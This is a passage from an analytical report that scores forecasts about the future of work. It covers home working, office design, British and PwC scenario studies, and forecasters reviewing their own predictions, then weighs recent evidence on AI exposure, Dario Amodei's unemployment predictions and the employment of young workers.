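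But the pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because home working did not return to its old level when the emergency ended. The pandemic seems to have forced firms to try something that many could have done earlier. If so, the people who had claimed only that more work could be done at home came closest. The Ctrip trial had shown this for one kind of job, and the Japanese focus group had named saving travel time as an attraction, which is the main benefit for British home workers.

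The young workers were also partly right about managers. In the American survey, 61% of firms said remote work was limited by jobs that people could not fully do from home, and about 12% cited productivity. Barrero and colleagues add that firms rely largely on watching people in person and have not developed a good alternative for supervising remote staff. The young workers' other worry, document security, was not among the two most common concerns.

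Evidence on productivity since the pandemic is less favourable than the first Ctrip trial, published in 2015. British home workers report enjoying their work less and, if anything, getting slightly less done, perhaps because they combine it with other activities. They sleep, rest and exercise more, and do more unpaid work at home.

Neither the focus groups nor the business leaders foresaw that a pandemic would trigger the shift to home working. CBRE listed disease, along with recession and geopolitical change, among the things that might "disrupt our lives without warning" before 2030, but did not connect it with home working.

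### Traditional offices in the minority

CBRE's main prediction about buildings was that "traditional workplaces will be in the minority" in 2030. It used "traditional" to mean rows of desks or cubicles, a few private offices for senior staff and a handful of meeting rooms. The alternative was mostly activity-based working, in which few people have their own desk and everyone moves between quiet rooms, shared tables and social areas during the day.

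CBRE did not say whether its prediction for 2030 meant a minority of buildings, floor space or office workers, or which countries it covered. Statistical offices do not appear to classify workplaces the way the prediction does, so checking it in 2030 will probably depend on surveys by companies that design or let offices.

CBRE's own evidence in 2014 did not quite support a majority. It estimated that 30 to 50% of new workplaces for major corporations in Western countries reflected the new thinking, and 15 to 25% in Asia. If firms refit their offices every ten to fifteen years, nearly every office would have had a refit by 2030. If the share of new workplaces stayed the same, traditional offices would still be the majority or close to it in Western countries, so the prediction needed adoption to keep accelerating. CBRE also admitted that its figures came from design firms with large corporate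 clients and that the share was likely to be lower elsewhere.

FMLink's *Don't Blink*, a shorter version by the CBRE strategist Peter Andrew, made the trend look more established than the full report did. It said new-style offices made up "more than 50 percent" of leading design firms' new work for multinationals, counting both activity-based offices and those where everyone keeps a desk but has plenty of shared space. It also said Asian financial firms had "rapidly adopted" desk sharing since 2012, with 9,300 staff in 2012, 63,000 in 2015 and 122,000 in 2018. The article came from a talk in October 2014, so only the 2012 figure could have been a result. The full report describes the later ones as the firms' targets and projections.

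Hybrid work may yet make CBRE's prediction about shared desks come true. If staff spend two days a week at home, two desks in five are empty on an average day, and sharing them saves rent. But CBRE expected the change because creative work needed a variety of spaces, and it warned that firms that shared desks only to save money would do it badly. Offices that adopt shared desks to cut costs would therefore be evidence for its prediction but against its reasoning.

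CBRE was more careful about coworking, where freelancers and small firms share an office. It reported that coworking centres had about 200,000 members worldwide and that membership was doubling every year, but called the future share of such offices "unclear". Upwork's method would have given 13 billion members by 2030, after sixteen doublings, which is more than the world's population.

### Does the office matter more?

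Of CBRE's interviewees, 77% (about 54 people) thought the physical workplace would become more important even as virtual work became easier. The interviewees included property managers, developers, designers and workplace consultants, whose work depends on offices being important.

The forecasts about the office's importance were wrong if importance means how much people use offices. People spend far fewer working days there than they did in 2014. Demand for office space has also fallen, and the US office vacancy rate passed 20% for the first time in 2024, according to the ratings firm Moody's.

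The interviewees' reasons have held up better than their conclusion. They argued that some work, such as solving a problem together at a whiteboard, needs people in the same room, and that chance conversations are hard to reproduce online. In another study in the 2026 collection, Nestoriak and Oh examined how the tasks in American jobs related to whether employers allowed regular home working. Employers were less likely to allow it in jobs with a lot of coworker interaction and more likely to allow it in jobs with mainly mental tasks. Complex interaction of other kinds was associated with remote work, so dealing with people does not in itself require an office.

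A company that had rented more office space because of the forecast would have lost money. The 77% could still be defended on the grounds that each day in the office now matters more because there are fewer of them. That may be true for a team that meets every Tuesday, but nobody in 2014 proposed a way to measure it.

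## Scenarios and trend reports from professional bodies and advisers

Upwork's forecast of a freelance majority can be tested because it gave a share and a year. Other advisers and professional bodies of the time mostly avoided forecasting. Some described several possible futures, and others described existing trends and asked readers what might come next. Their reports contain few testable statements, and most of the figures they gave for a specific year were wrong.

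### How a team built four versions of 2030

In February 2014 the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, the public body that also commissioned the British job projections, published *The Future of Work* (Störmer, Patscha and colleagues, 2014), a study of the labour market in 2030. The foresight consultancy Z_punkt, the University of South Wales and the Commission's own staff carried out the study in six steps.

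1. **Collecting material.** They read more than 300 publications and interviewed 23 experts. From these they chose 13 trends that they expected to continue, such as an ageing population and the growth of "big data". They also chose ten disruptions, which they thought less likely but which would break the trends.
2. **Sorting by uncertainty.** They drew up 25 factors behind the trends and disruptions, and rated each for impact and uncertainty. Factors with a strong and fairly certain effect, such as the age of the workforce, became "givens" that hardly differ between scenarios.
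3. **Finding the drivers.** They estimated how strongly the remaining factors affect one another and kept 12, including global trade, employment contracts and public funding for training.
4. **Listing outcomes.** They wrote three or four possible outcomes for each factor. Regulation might strengthen employees' rights, for example, or employers might find ways round it.
5. **Checking consistency.** They scored every pair of outcomes from −3 (the two could hardly coexist) to 3 (they fit well together).
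6. **Writing the stories.** Software found the combinations with the highest scores and grouped them into four clusters. The team then turned each cluster into a story, often working backwards from 2030.

Eight of the factors had four possible outcomes and four had three, which gives about 5.3 million combinations (4⁸ × 3⁴). The team narrowed these down by judging 886 pairs of outcomes. A high score means the team thought the outcomes could occur together, not that they were likely to occur.

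The four scenarios were:

- **Forced Flexibility**, the "business-as-usual" case. The economy grows by 2.2% a year, employers gain power, and low-skilled workers lose security.
- **The Great Divide.** High-tech industries grow strongly, but inequality reaches a record.
- **Skills Activism.** Software takes over professional work, starting with accountancy and followed by insurance and law. Unemployment rises fast, and the government responds with a huge retraining programme.
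- **Innovation Adaptation.** The economy stagnates, and firms survive by using cheap technology and as few staff as possible.

### Which disruptions arrived

Störmer and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the disruptions or say how to tell whether one had happened, so the verdicts below rely partly on judgement.

| Disruption | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Migrants leave Britain for emerging economies | No. Net migration to Britain passed 800,000 in the year to June 2023 |
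| Workers choose employers by their values | No agreed measure |
| Zero-hour contracts become the norm | No. They cover only a few percent of workers |
| Learning anywhere, at any time | Partly. Online courses have spread, but universities remain |
| AI and robots enter highly skilled work | Yes for AI, much less for robots |
| De-globalisation | Partly. Tariffs and export controls have increased, but world trade has kept growing |
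| Britain loses its lead in key industries | No agreed measure |
| Cyber crime and congestion disrupt the internet | Partly. Cyber crime has grown, but the network has coped |
| Resource conflicts threaten supply | Yes. Energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| Partial break-up of the European Union | Yes, but only Britain left |

Three of the ten events clearly happened, a high number given that the team considered them unlikely. Britain's exit from the EU was less surprising than it now seems, though, because the government had already proposed a referendum. Neither the list of trends nor the list of disruptions includes a pandemic.

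The passage on AI was perceptive. Störmer and colleagues wrote that machines might take over services then provided by highly paid experts, such as diagnosis and legal advice, and that medium- and high-skilled jobs in analysis and management would disappear. But their chapter on trends contradicted the forecast about analysts by naming "uniquely human, analytical or interactive contributions" as the main value that workers could still add.

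In Skills Activism, software that destroys jobs arrives in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and the government has rescued the economy from near collapse by the mid-2020s. The software arrived a little later than that, but mass unemployment did not follow. More people in Britain were in work in 2026 than before the pandemic.

Forced Flexibility assumes that none of the disruptions happens, so it no longer fitted Britain once the country left the EU in 2020. Economic growth has also averaged well below 2.2% a year since 2014. Britain has so far had capable AI, weak growth and rising employment, a combination that appears in none of the four scenarios. But the team described the scenarios as "not mutually exclusive", so a defender can take the weak growth from one, the AI from another and the insecure low-paid work from a third.

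### The numbers inside the scenarios

The study also contains ordinary forecasts, mostly quoted from other organisations. Five whose target years have arrived or passed are easy to check. The population forecast comes from the study's appendix, *Trends and Disruptions* (2014).

| Statement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Britain will have 68 million people by mid-2022 | Just under 68 million |
| London will have 10.3 million people in about 2025 | About 9.1 million in 2024 |
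| Generation Y will be over half the workforce by 2020 | Roughly 40 to 45% |
| 25 million people will be on zero-hour contracts by 2020, if the growth trend and the law do not change | About 1 million |
| The top financial centre will be in Asia in 2022 (the view of two thirds of British investment bankers in a survey) | New York, with London second in the best-known ranking |

The population forecast was the only good one. (The London figure may be a little unfair, because the sources behind it may have drawn the city's boundary differently.)

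The forecast for zero-hour contracts, which guarantee no hours of work, has the same flaw as Upwork's on a larger scale. Just over 1 million people had such contracts in 2013, so reaching the forecast 25 million by 2020 would have required growth of 58% a year. The team also gave a more cautious figure of at least half the workforce by 2030, assuming that three quarters of workers in care, retail, transport, hospitality and education would be on these contracts. Those industries employ only about half of British workers, so even that high share would amount to less than 40% of the workforce.

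In *Minority report* (2014), a blog post about the study, UKCES conceded that "we can't give perfect predictions" but hoped that the research would still guide people's choices. That is a reasonable aim for the stories, but the zero-hours figure could have misled anyone who used it to choose a career or draft a law.

### PwC's three worlds

*The future of work: A journey to 2022* (2014), by the consultancy PwC, covered only the next eight years. It updated scenarios that PwC had developed in 2007 with an Oxford institute. The report described three "worlds", which differed in whether people put individual or collective interests first and whether companies grew larger or broke up.

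- **Blue:** Huge companies dominate. They offer job security, and in return staff accept constant monitoring of their performance and health.
- **Green:** Customers and staff force companies to put social and environmental goals first.
- **Orange:** Large companies decline and networks of small, specialised firms replace them, hiring people project by project.

This scheme is hard to prove wrong, because PwC wrote that most organisations would probably be a mix of all three and that "no one model will prevail". The 480 personnel managers it surveyed were also split, with 31% planning for something like the Blue World, 36% for the Green and 31% for the Orange. On its own, as a forecast for the whole economy, the Orange World would have failed, because large companies still dominate and the share of Americans working as independent contractors was the same in 2023 as in 2005.

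*Managing tomorrow's people*, a PwC report on the economic downturn, placed the same three worlds in 2020. The 2014 report moved them to 2022, and PwC later described four worlds for 2030, with Red and Yellow replacing Orange. Moving the date is normal when a firm updates its thinking, but no version has been checked against what happened by its target year.

PwC's timeline of eight imagined events, one for each year from 2015 to 2022, is the easiest part to check, although PwC probably meant the events as illustrations. The event for 2021, "Licences granted for driverless cars", came true on time when California allowed two companies to run commercial services, although the state had issued permits for testing without a driver earlier. PwC imagined a fully automated hotel in 2022. A hotel in Japan opened with robot receptionists in 2015, but it still needed human staff and later retired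 many of the robots. The student riots over a lack of jobs that PwC imagined for 2020 did not happen, and most campuses were closed that year. PwC also imagined a $10 tablet computer in 2016 and a Chinese doctor operating remotely on a patient in Ghana in 2019, but neither seems to have happened.

The personnel managers PwC surveyed made one numerical forecast, with 46% expecting contractors and temporary workers to make up at least a fifth of their workforce by 2022. The forecast was about their own companies, so national statistics can't show whether it came true. To check it, PwC would have had to survey the same people again.

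PwC also asked 10,000 members of the public what would transform work over the next five to ten years. They could choose technology, scarce resources and climate change, shifts in economic power, demographic change or urbanisation, but not disease. Workplace Insight complained at the time that any report on the future of work is "primarily and perhaps unwittingly about the present", and the list of options supports that.

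### What the professional associations put on record

The Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development (CIPD), Britain's professional association for personnel managers, had over 130,000 members in 2013. That year its report *Megatrends* described seven changes over roughly the previous 30 years, including the decline of manufacturing, an ageing workforce and falling trade union membership. The institute wrote that it did this "not to predict the future", and the report contains no dated forecasts. It includes 16 questions for discussion.

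Some of CIPD's questions now have answers. It asked whether full-time permanent employees, about 60% of the workforce since 1997, would remain a stable share over the next decade. They did, since the number of full-time employees has grown at least as fast as total employment. It also asked "Have we seen the end of the pay rise?" Real pay in Britain took more than a decade to regain its 2008 level, so the worry was justified. Because CIPD only asked these questions, it can't be credited with correct forecasts or faulted for wrong ones.

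The report puts people aged 50 and over at 21% of those in work in 1992 and 29% in 2013. Extending that trend in a straight line gives almost 34% in 2025, very close to the actual share of about a third. CIPD could have published that forecast at little risk. It was more alert than most to the possibility that globalisation would reverse, as it had after the First World War. Seven months later, Störmer and colleagues listed de-globalisation as a disruption, but treated the globalisation of business as a given in all four scenarios.

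The Chartered Management Institute (CMI), a professional body for managers, produced *Management 2020* (2014) with a group of British members of parliament and business leaders. The report opens with six challenges, such as training managers properly, making better use of technology and working across cultures. Only two of the six include both a number and a year.

One forecast was that "Generation Y" and "Millennials" would make up 75% of the workforce by 2025. CMI took the figure from a survey report by Deloitte's global organisation and listed it among the challenges facing Britain. The two names normally refer to the same people, those born between about 1980 and 2000. They were 25 to 45 years old in 2025, and would be about half of British workers if the age distribution were the one CIPD published for 2013. Counting everyone born since 1980 raises the share only to about 61%. This was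 one of the easiest forecasts to get right, because everyone who would be working in 2025 had already been born.

The other is that Britain would need a million new managers by 2020, or almost 200,000 a year. This probably includes replacements for managers who retire or leave, as the BLS figures for job openings do. Employment statistics show how many managers there are, not how many people became managers for the first time or how many the country needed, so nobody can say whether the number was right. It may still have been useful for arguing that firms should train new managers.

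The institutes' main statements on skills, ageing, flexible work and management contain only two figures with a target date. One was wrong and the other can't be checked. The CMI introduction also predicts that more organisations will operate across borders and that technology will make communication skills more valuable. Both predictions are plausible, but CMI gave no way to measure them.

### Forecasters who marked their own work

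Lynda Gratton, a professor at London Business School, is one of the few people to have publicly reviewed their own forecasts. In 2009 and 2010 she ran a research consortium with a group of companies. She explained in an article for the website HRZone that she started from five forces (technology, globalisation, demography and longevity, society, and natural resources) and collected "hard facts" about each. She then invented people and described a day in their lives in 2025. In the "default future", Jill in London switches between messages and virtual meetings from morning to night, and Amon, a freelancer in Cairo, hardly meets anyone. In the "crafted future", Miguel in Brazil solves transport problems online with planners in India. She turned the stories into a book, *The Shift*, in 2011.

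Gratton reviewed them at the start of 2024, a year before the target date, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictions for the Workplace of 2025, Revisited*. She thinks she was right about fragmented days, isolation and the demand for flexibility. She had imagined independent workers who enjoyed their freedom. Some do, but for many others gig work turned out to be badly paid and unregulated. She says she was wrong to expect that holograms and avatars would be in wide use by 2025 and that globalisation would continue, and that she underestimated how quickly people would take up generative AI. She did not foresee the pandemic, and suggests that inviting health specialists might have put it on her list as an unlikely but serious risk.

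The successes are harder to judge than the errors. Gratton writes that isolation is "many people's reality" but gives no figures for 2009 or 2024, so readers can't tell whether it increased. She had also described two futures, one hopeful and one gloomy, based on the same technology, so elements of both were always likely to come true. Raconteur, a business magazine, concluded on the eve of 2025 that they had. The clearest number in her review is a projection from the time that 5 billion people would be online by 2025. This was slightly too low, as about 5.5 billion were online in 2024, but Gratton does not assess it.

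The Canadian personnel executive Brian Daly looked back at predictions for "workforce 2020" as that year began. In Canadian HR Reporter's *A look back at predictions made 10 years ago*, he judges many of them "reasonably accurate", which is generous given his findings that the mass move to temporary and contract work had not happened and that the prediction that a large part of the workforce would work from home was only partly right. He rated the predictions about lifelong learning and social media more highly. Daly does not name the books and articles he reviewed, so nobody can repeat his assessment.

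Daly himself thought a massive shift to home working was unlikely in the next five years, though it might come by 2035 or 2040. Within months, about four in ten Canadian workers were at home. He correctly thought AI was unlikely to disrupt the wider workforce massively by 2025. He based both forecasts on the rule that people overestimate change over five years and underestimate it over longer periods.

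Cohen (2025), in *What Will 2025 Look Like*, was even more satisfied, calling many of her group's 2011 predictions, including hybrid work, "remarkably accurate". Hybrid work is a doubtful success, however, for anyone who did not expect a pandemic. All three reviewers chose which predictions to discuss and what counted as success, and each reached a mostly favourable verdict.

### The argument that job forecasts are futile

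Dellot, Mason and Wallace-Stephens (2019) made a serious case against single-number forecasts in their scenario report *The Four Futures of Work*, published by the RSA, a British charity with a research centre on work. They pointed out that estimates of the share of British jobs at risk ranged from about 5% to 35%, and that MIT Technology Review had found 18 automation predictions, and they called such forecasts "futile in the face of the vast complexity" of the forces involved. They argued that commentators see a machine do one thing and assume it will soon do many others, and that people lose patience with slow technologies and underestimate exponential growth.

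They therefore wrote four scenarios for Britain in 2035, using much the same method as Störmer and colleagues. They compared the uncertainties to dials that can be set to different levels and combined into a coherent picture. In the first scenario, technology companies automate quickly and unemployment creeps up. In the second, sensors and ratings track workers constantly. In the third, a crash like that of 2008 leaves little money for innovation. In the fourth, automation is modest and jobs grow in care, education and entertainment.

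The best reason to write several scenarios instead of a single forecast is that a government that can't tell which future is coming can look for policies that would help in all of them. Dellot and colleagues call these "no regret" proposals. Personal accounts to pay for lifelong learning might be one. The oil company Shell pioneered scenario planning in the 1970s for a similar purpose, to test its drilling plans.

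Most of the figures in the 5% to 35% range are exposure estimates that count different things, so they can differ without contradicting one another, and their spread does not show that forecasting is futile. Numerical forecasts have a mixed record. BLS was almost exactly right about healthcare practitioners and badly wrong about sales jobs, and because it published numbers, it can find out where its method fails. Dellot and colleagues wrote that self-driving cars might be visible in most major cities within twenty years or might "come to nothing", so nothing that happens by 2039 can show them what they got wrong.

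Policies that suit every scenario may also not suit events that the scenarios leave out. The RSA's summaries include a financial crash but no pandemic, and the report came out a year before Covid-19. Britain then had to design its wage-support scheme within weeks.

Scenario writers can reply that a good set of scenarios prepares people for surprises, and that accuracy was never the point. Gratton suggests that the work may have prepared the leaders in her consortium for the changes that followed. One could test this by comparing companies that took part with similar ones that did not, but neither Gratton nor PwC reports such a comparison. The evidence that scenarios improve decisions is therefore no stronger than the evidence that they predict events.

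A scenario that cannot turn out wrong earns no credit when something like it happens. A long enough list of disruptions will always include some that occur, and the 2030 study considered many more than the ten it published. Probabilities would have helped distinguish foresight from simply listing possibilities. For example, two forecasters could both have included Britain leaving the EU in a list of ten disruptions, but if one had given it a 60% chance and the other 10%, their Brier scores on that question would have been 0.16 and 0.81, where lower is better.

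## How much weight current claims about AI and jobs deserve

Most claims from 2025 and 2026 about AI and jobs have target years between 2027 and 2035, so nobody can score them yet. But they come from much the same methods as the 2014 forecasts, and payroll records and surveys already cover more than three years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Exposure estimates based on chatbot use

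Frey and Osborne's workshop labelled whole occupations, whereas researchers now usually rate single tasks. In a widely used set of ratings from 2023, Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues gave a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026, combined these ratings with records of how people use Claude, the company's AI model. It counted a task if a model could speed it up and people used Claude for it at work often enough. Fully automated use got full weight, and use in which a person works with the model got half. If someone spends 50% of the day on tasks that Claude automates, 30% on tasks it helps with and 20% on other things, the job's "observed exposure" is 65%.

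Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Across computing and mathematical jobs, models could speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%.

This improves on a workshop's guesses because it records what people already do with the technology. But it covers one company's customers, many of whom are programmers, and gives no date for any effect on jobs. Microsoft's Copilot scores have the same limits, and the Chicago Fed found that employment grew in the occupations with the highest scores.

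Anthropic's researchers compared their exposure measure with the official employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of extra exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, so on this basis alone employment of programmers would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than employment of cooks. The link is weak, and agreement between two forecasts doesn't test either one. As a caution about such work, the researchers noted that an earlier measure had classed about a quarter of American jobs as easy to move abroad, yet most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later.

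### What company leaders predicted

The most quoted dated prediction comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces how it changed:

- **May 2025:** AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.
- **January 2026:** AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or very badly paid.
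- **May 2026:** Automation multiplies what people can do. "If you automate 90% of the job, then everyone does the 10%", and that 10% expands to fill their time.
- **June 2026:** Large and lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

In the same month, Anthropic (2026) wrote in a policy paper that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor", but gave no date. In November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) presented the CEO's earlier warning as current news. Counting five years from that headline gives a deadline in late 2031, eighteen months after the original one. The article's summary also changed "half" of entry-level jobs to "some".

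Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, disagreed with his chief executive in July 2026 about AI's effect on jobs. McCrory saw no significant effect on the American labour market so far, and did not expect AI to have raised unemployment noticeably by July 2027. Both men work for the company that makes Claude, so access to inside information about AI evidently isn't enough to settle what will happen to jobs. Readers also can't use the company's commercial interest to decide which of them to discount, because a warning about mass unemployment advertises how powerful the product is, and reassurance makes regulation seem less urgent.

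### Employers, official projections and new scenarios

For a January 2025 report, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 companies employing over 14 million people. It forecast 170 million new jobs worldwide by 2030 and 92 million lost, a net gain of 78 million. Its 2016 survey had led it to forecast a net loss. About 40% of the companies expected to cut staff where AI could automate tasks, yet the Forum attributed 11 million new jobs and 9 million lost ones to AI and data processing, a net gain of 2 million. Anyone will be able to check total employment in 2030, but not how many jobs AI created or eliminated. Gartner's forecast of jobs lost and gained had the same defect.

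In its 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers AI's effects occupation by occupation. It expects AI to reduce the need for insurance claims adjusters and car damage appraisers, and chatbots to solve most of the problems that IT support staff handle now. It also expects automation to reduce computer programmers' share of employment. But it expects firms to need more software developers, network architects and computer systems analysts, partly because they are investing in AI, and more training specialists to teach other workers. Frey and Osborne also rated developers as less likely to be automated than programmers.

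These projections aren't evidence against a prediction of mass unemployment. The Bureau assumes full employment in the final year, so its method could not produce 10% unemployment whatever effect AI had.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by economists at Anthropic, models the American economy up to 2030. The user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much faster it makes the work, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates. The model then calculates growth, wages and unemployment. The table shows three sets of choices.

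| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% now) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Employment in office, sales, professional and managerial work | barely changed | about −4% | about −21% |
| Unemployment | about 0.1 points higher | within the historical range | about 12% |

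Korinek and colleagues call these scenarios, not predictions, and give no probabilities. But unlike the British scenarios for 2030, each one includes numbers, so readers will be able to check in 2030 which was closest. They also asked 10,980 American adults for their expectations and ran the typical answers through the model. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of around 5%, and about 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme one.

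Outside economists who read a draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated what was already visible, and some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all.

### What has happened to young workers

The best-known measurements come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of Stanford University, who used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, using the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and compared how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT came out.

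| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | about +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The 19% comes from the last two rows of the table (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The actual number of young people in exposed jobs has fallen by 11%.

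The gap also overstates how much work young people have lost overall, because someone who becomes a nursing assistant instead of a bookkeeper lowers employment in the more exposed jobs and raises it in the less exposed ones. About 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. Employment in those occupations fell 11%, which removed about 6% of the age group's jobs, and growth in other occupations replaced most of them.

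The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a 13% decline, but that figure adjusted for each firm's overall hiring. On the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Comparing the current figure with the original 13% makes the gap seem to have grown by half in a year, which overstates the change.

In jobs exposed to AI, employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Young people's employment has fallen mostly in jobs where people use Claude to do tasks for them. In jobs where people mostly use it as a helper, employment was flat or rose, particularly among experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest AI is better at the written-down knowledge graduates bring from university than at what people learn on the job.

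Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found something similar in US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. In the most exposed fifth of industries, counted separately in each state, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, also found a link between exposure and falling employment in public survey data, but only for young workers. Their employment fell mainly because fewer people moved into a job directly from outside the workforce, for example from university.

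In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people in France have also fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Anthropic's researchers found that young Americans were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though that result was barely distinguishable from chance.

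### Why the studies disagree

Several studies nevertheless found little or no effect. They do not flatly contradict the payroll results, because they measured different things.

| Study | Comparison | Data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | June 2026 | 19% gap |
| Tucker | Young workers in more and less exposed industries | mid-2025 | 12% fall in the most exposed |
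| Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* | Danish chatbot users and non-users, and their workplaces | December 2024 | Pay and hours changed by less than 2% |
| Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* | Unemployment of recent graduates and other groups | August 2026 | No significant rise |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Someone who stays at university, keeps a student job or takes work in a less exposed occupation lowers employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu included some of these people by also counting those who say they want a job but are not looking for one. This made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but even the broader rate had not risen significantly in the summer of 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports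 that a smaller share of young graduates work in jobs that need no degree than in 2017, so they do not seem to be moving down to such jobs in large numbers either.

The Danish study is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI is replacing young workers. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employers. They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs as in the United States. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, one would expect the largest cuts where people use chatbots most, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use them had not cut young staff any more than other workplaces. In France, too, total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

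The comparison of firms could understate AI's effect. Firms that adopt AI early may be growing faster for other reasons, which would hide any cuts. Firms that have not adopted it may already be hiring less because they expect to adopt it, or because they are losing customers to firms that have. The Danish data also stop in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since. Still, the comparison is the best reason to doubt that AI caused most of the 19%.

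Interest rates are a rival explanation. They rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates may have hit some office industries harder. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. But the Stanford gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to rates. Tucker estimated that interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline by mid-2025.

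Education is a more serious rival explanation. Young people's employment grew 17.9 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The difference fell to 9.1 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. When they also allowed for interest rates and home working, it was 8.0 points, which could be due to chance.

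Coelli and Borland found something similar for the 2013 scores, where most of the apparent effect of automation risk disappeared within groups of routine and non-routine jobs. One difference is that AI may be best at exactly the knowledge people learn in college, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. If so, a comparison that removes the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI.

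ADP's data also overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations relative to the whole economy. In their 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys. They also say that estimates adjusted for each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to how they are calculated.

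Claims about office workers of all ages depend on the baseline. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implies. That trend is a naive forecast, and the actual figure, 31.9 million, is about 4.5% below it. Changing the starting year moved the naive forecast of total employment by more than 4.5%, so a shortfall of this size may be due more to the choice of years than to AI.

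A more solid finding is that white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But April 2023 came soon after a period of very heavy hiring, and the researchers mention the reversal of that hiring and interest rates as possible causes.

Evidence on unemployment by industry may be starting to point the other way. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs chart in which unemployment rises with AI exposure in finance, telecoms and other professional industries outside technology. McCrory found no such pattern when he compared occupations by how much of their work Claude automates. The chart reached the public through social media and a newspaper article, without a published method, so it deserves less weight for now.

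The evidence supports the view that hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI has slowed, and that AI caused some unknown part of the slowdown. It does not show a general loss of jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reached that conclusion in October 2025, after finding that the shares of workers in high, medium and low exposure jobs had hardly changed in 33 months. The Stanford data show the same for workers of all ages up to June 2026.

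### Amodei's prediction under the tests

In a May 2025 interview, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% "within one to five years", which means between May 2026 and May 2030. This forecast is worth testing in full because it has numbers and dates and reached a large audience. He published no calculation behind it.

Amodei's claim about unemployment is easy to check because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate every month. Nobody counts entry-level white-collar jobs, but the Stanford team's monthly figures for young workers in occupations exposed to AI are a reasonable substitute. The bigger difficulty is that Amodei said "could" without giving a probability, so in 2030 he can say that he only described a risk.

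The predicted direction was right for young workers in exposed jobs, though the decline had started before he spoke. It was wrong for unemployment, which averaged 4.3% in the United States in 2025 and was 4.0% in November 2026.

So far, job losses have been far smaller than predicted. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs has fallen by about 3% a year since November 2022. It would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on to reach half its 2022 level by May 2030. For unemployment to reach 10%, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work and looking for a job.

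It is too early to tell whether the timing was right. Nothing of the kind had happened by May 2026, when the period began, but more than three years are left.

The claim has done best at ranking occupations. The data show a decline among young people in office jobs, but mostly not among experienced staff in the same jobs.

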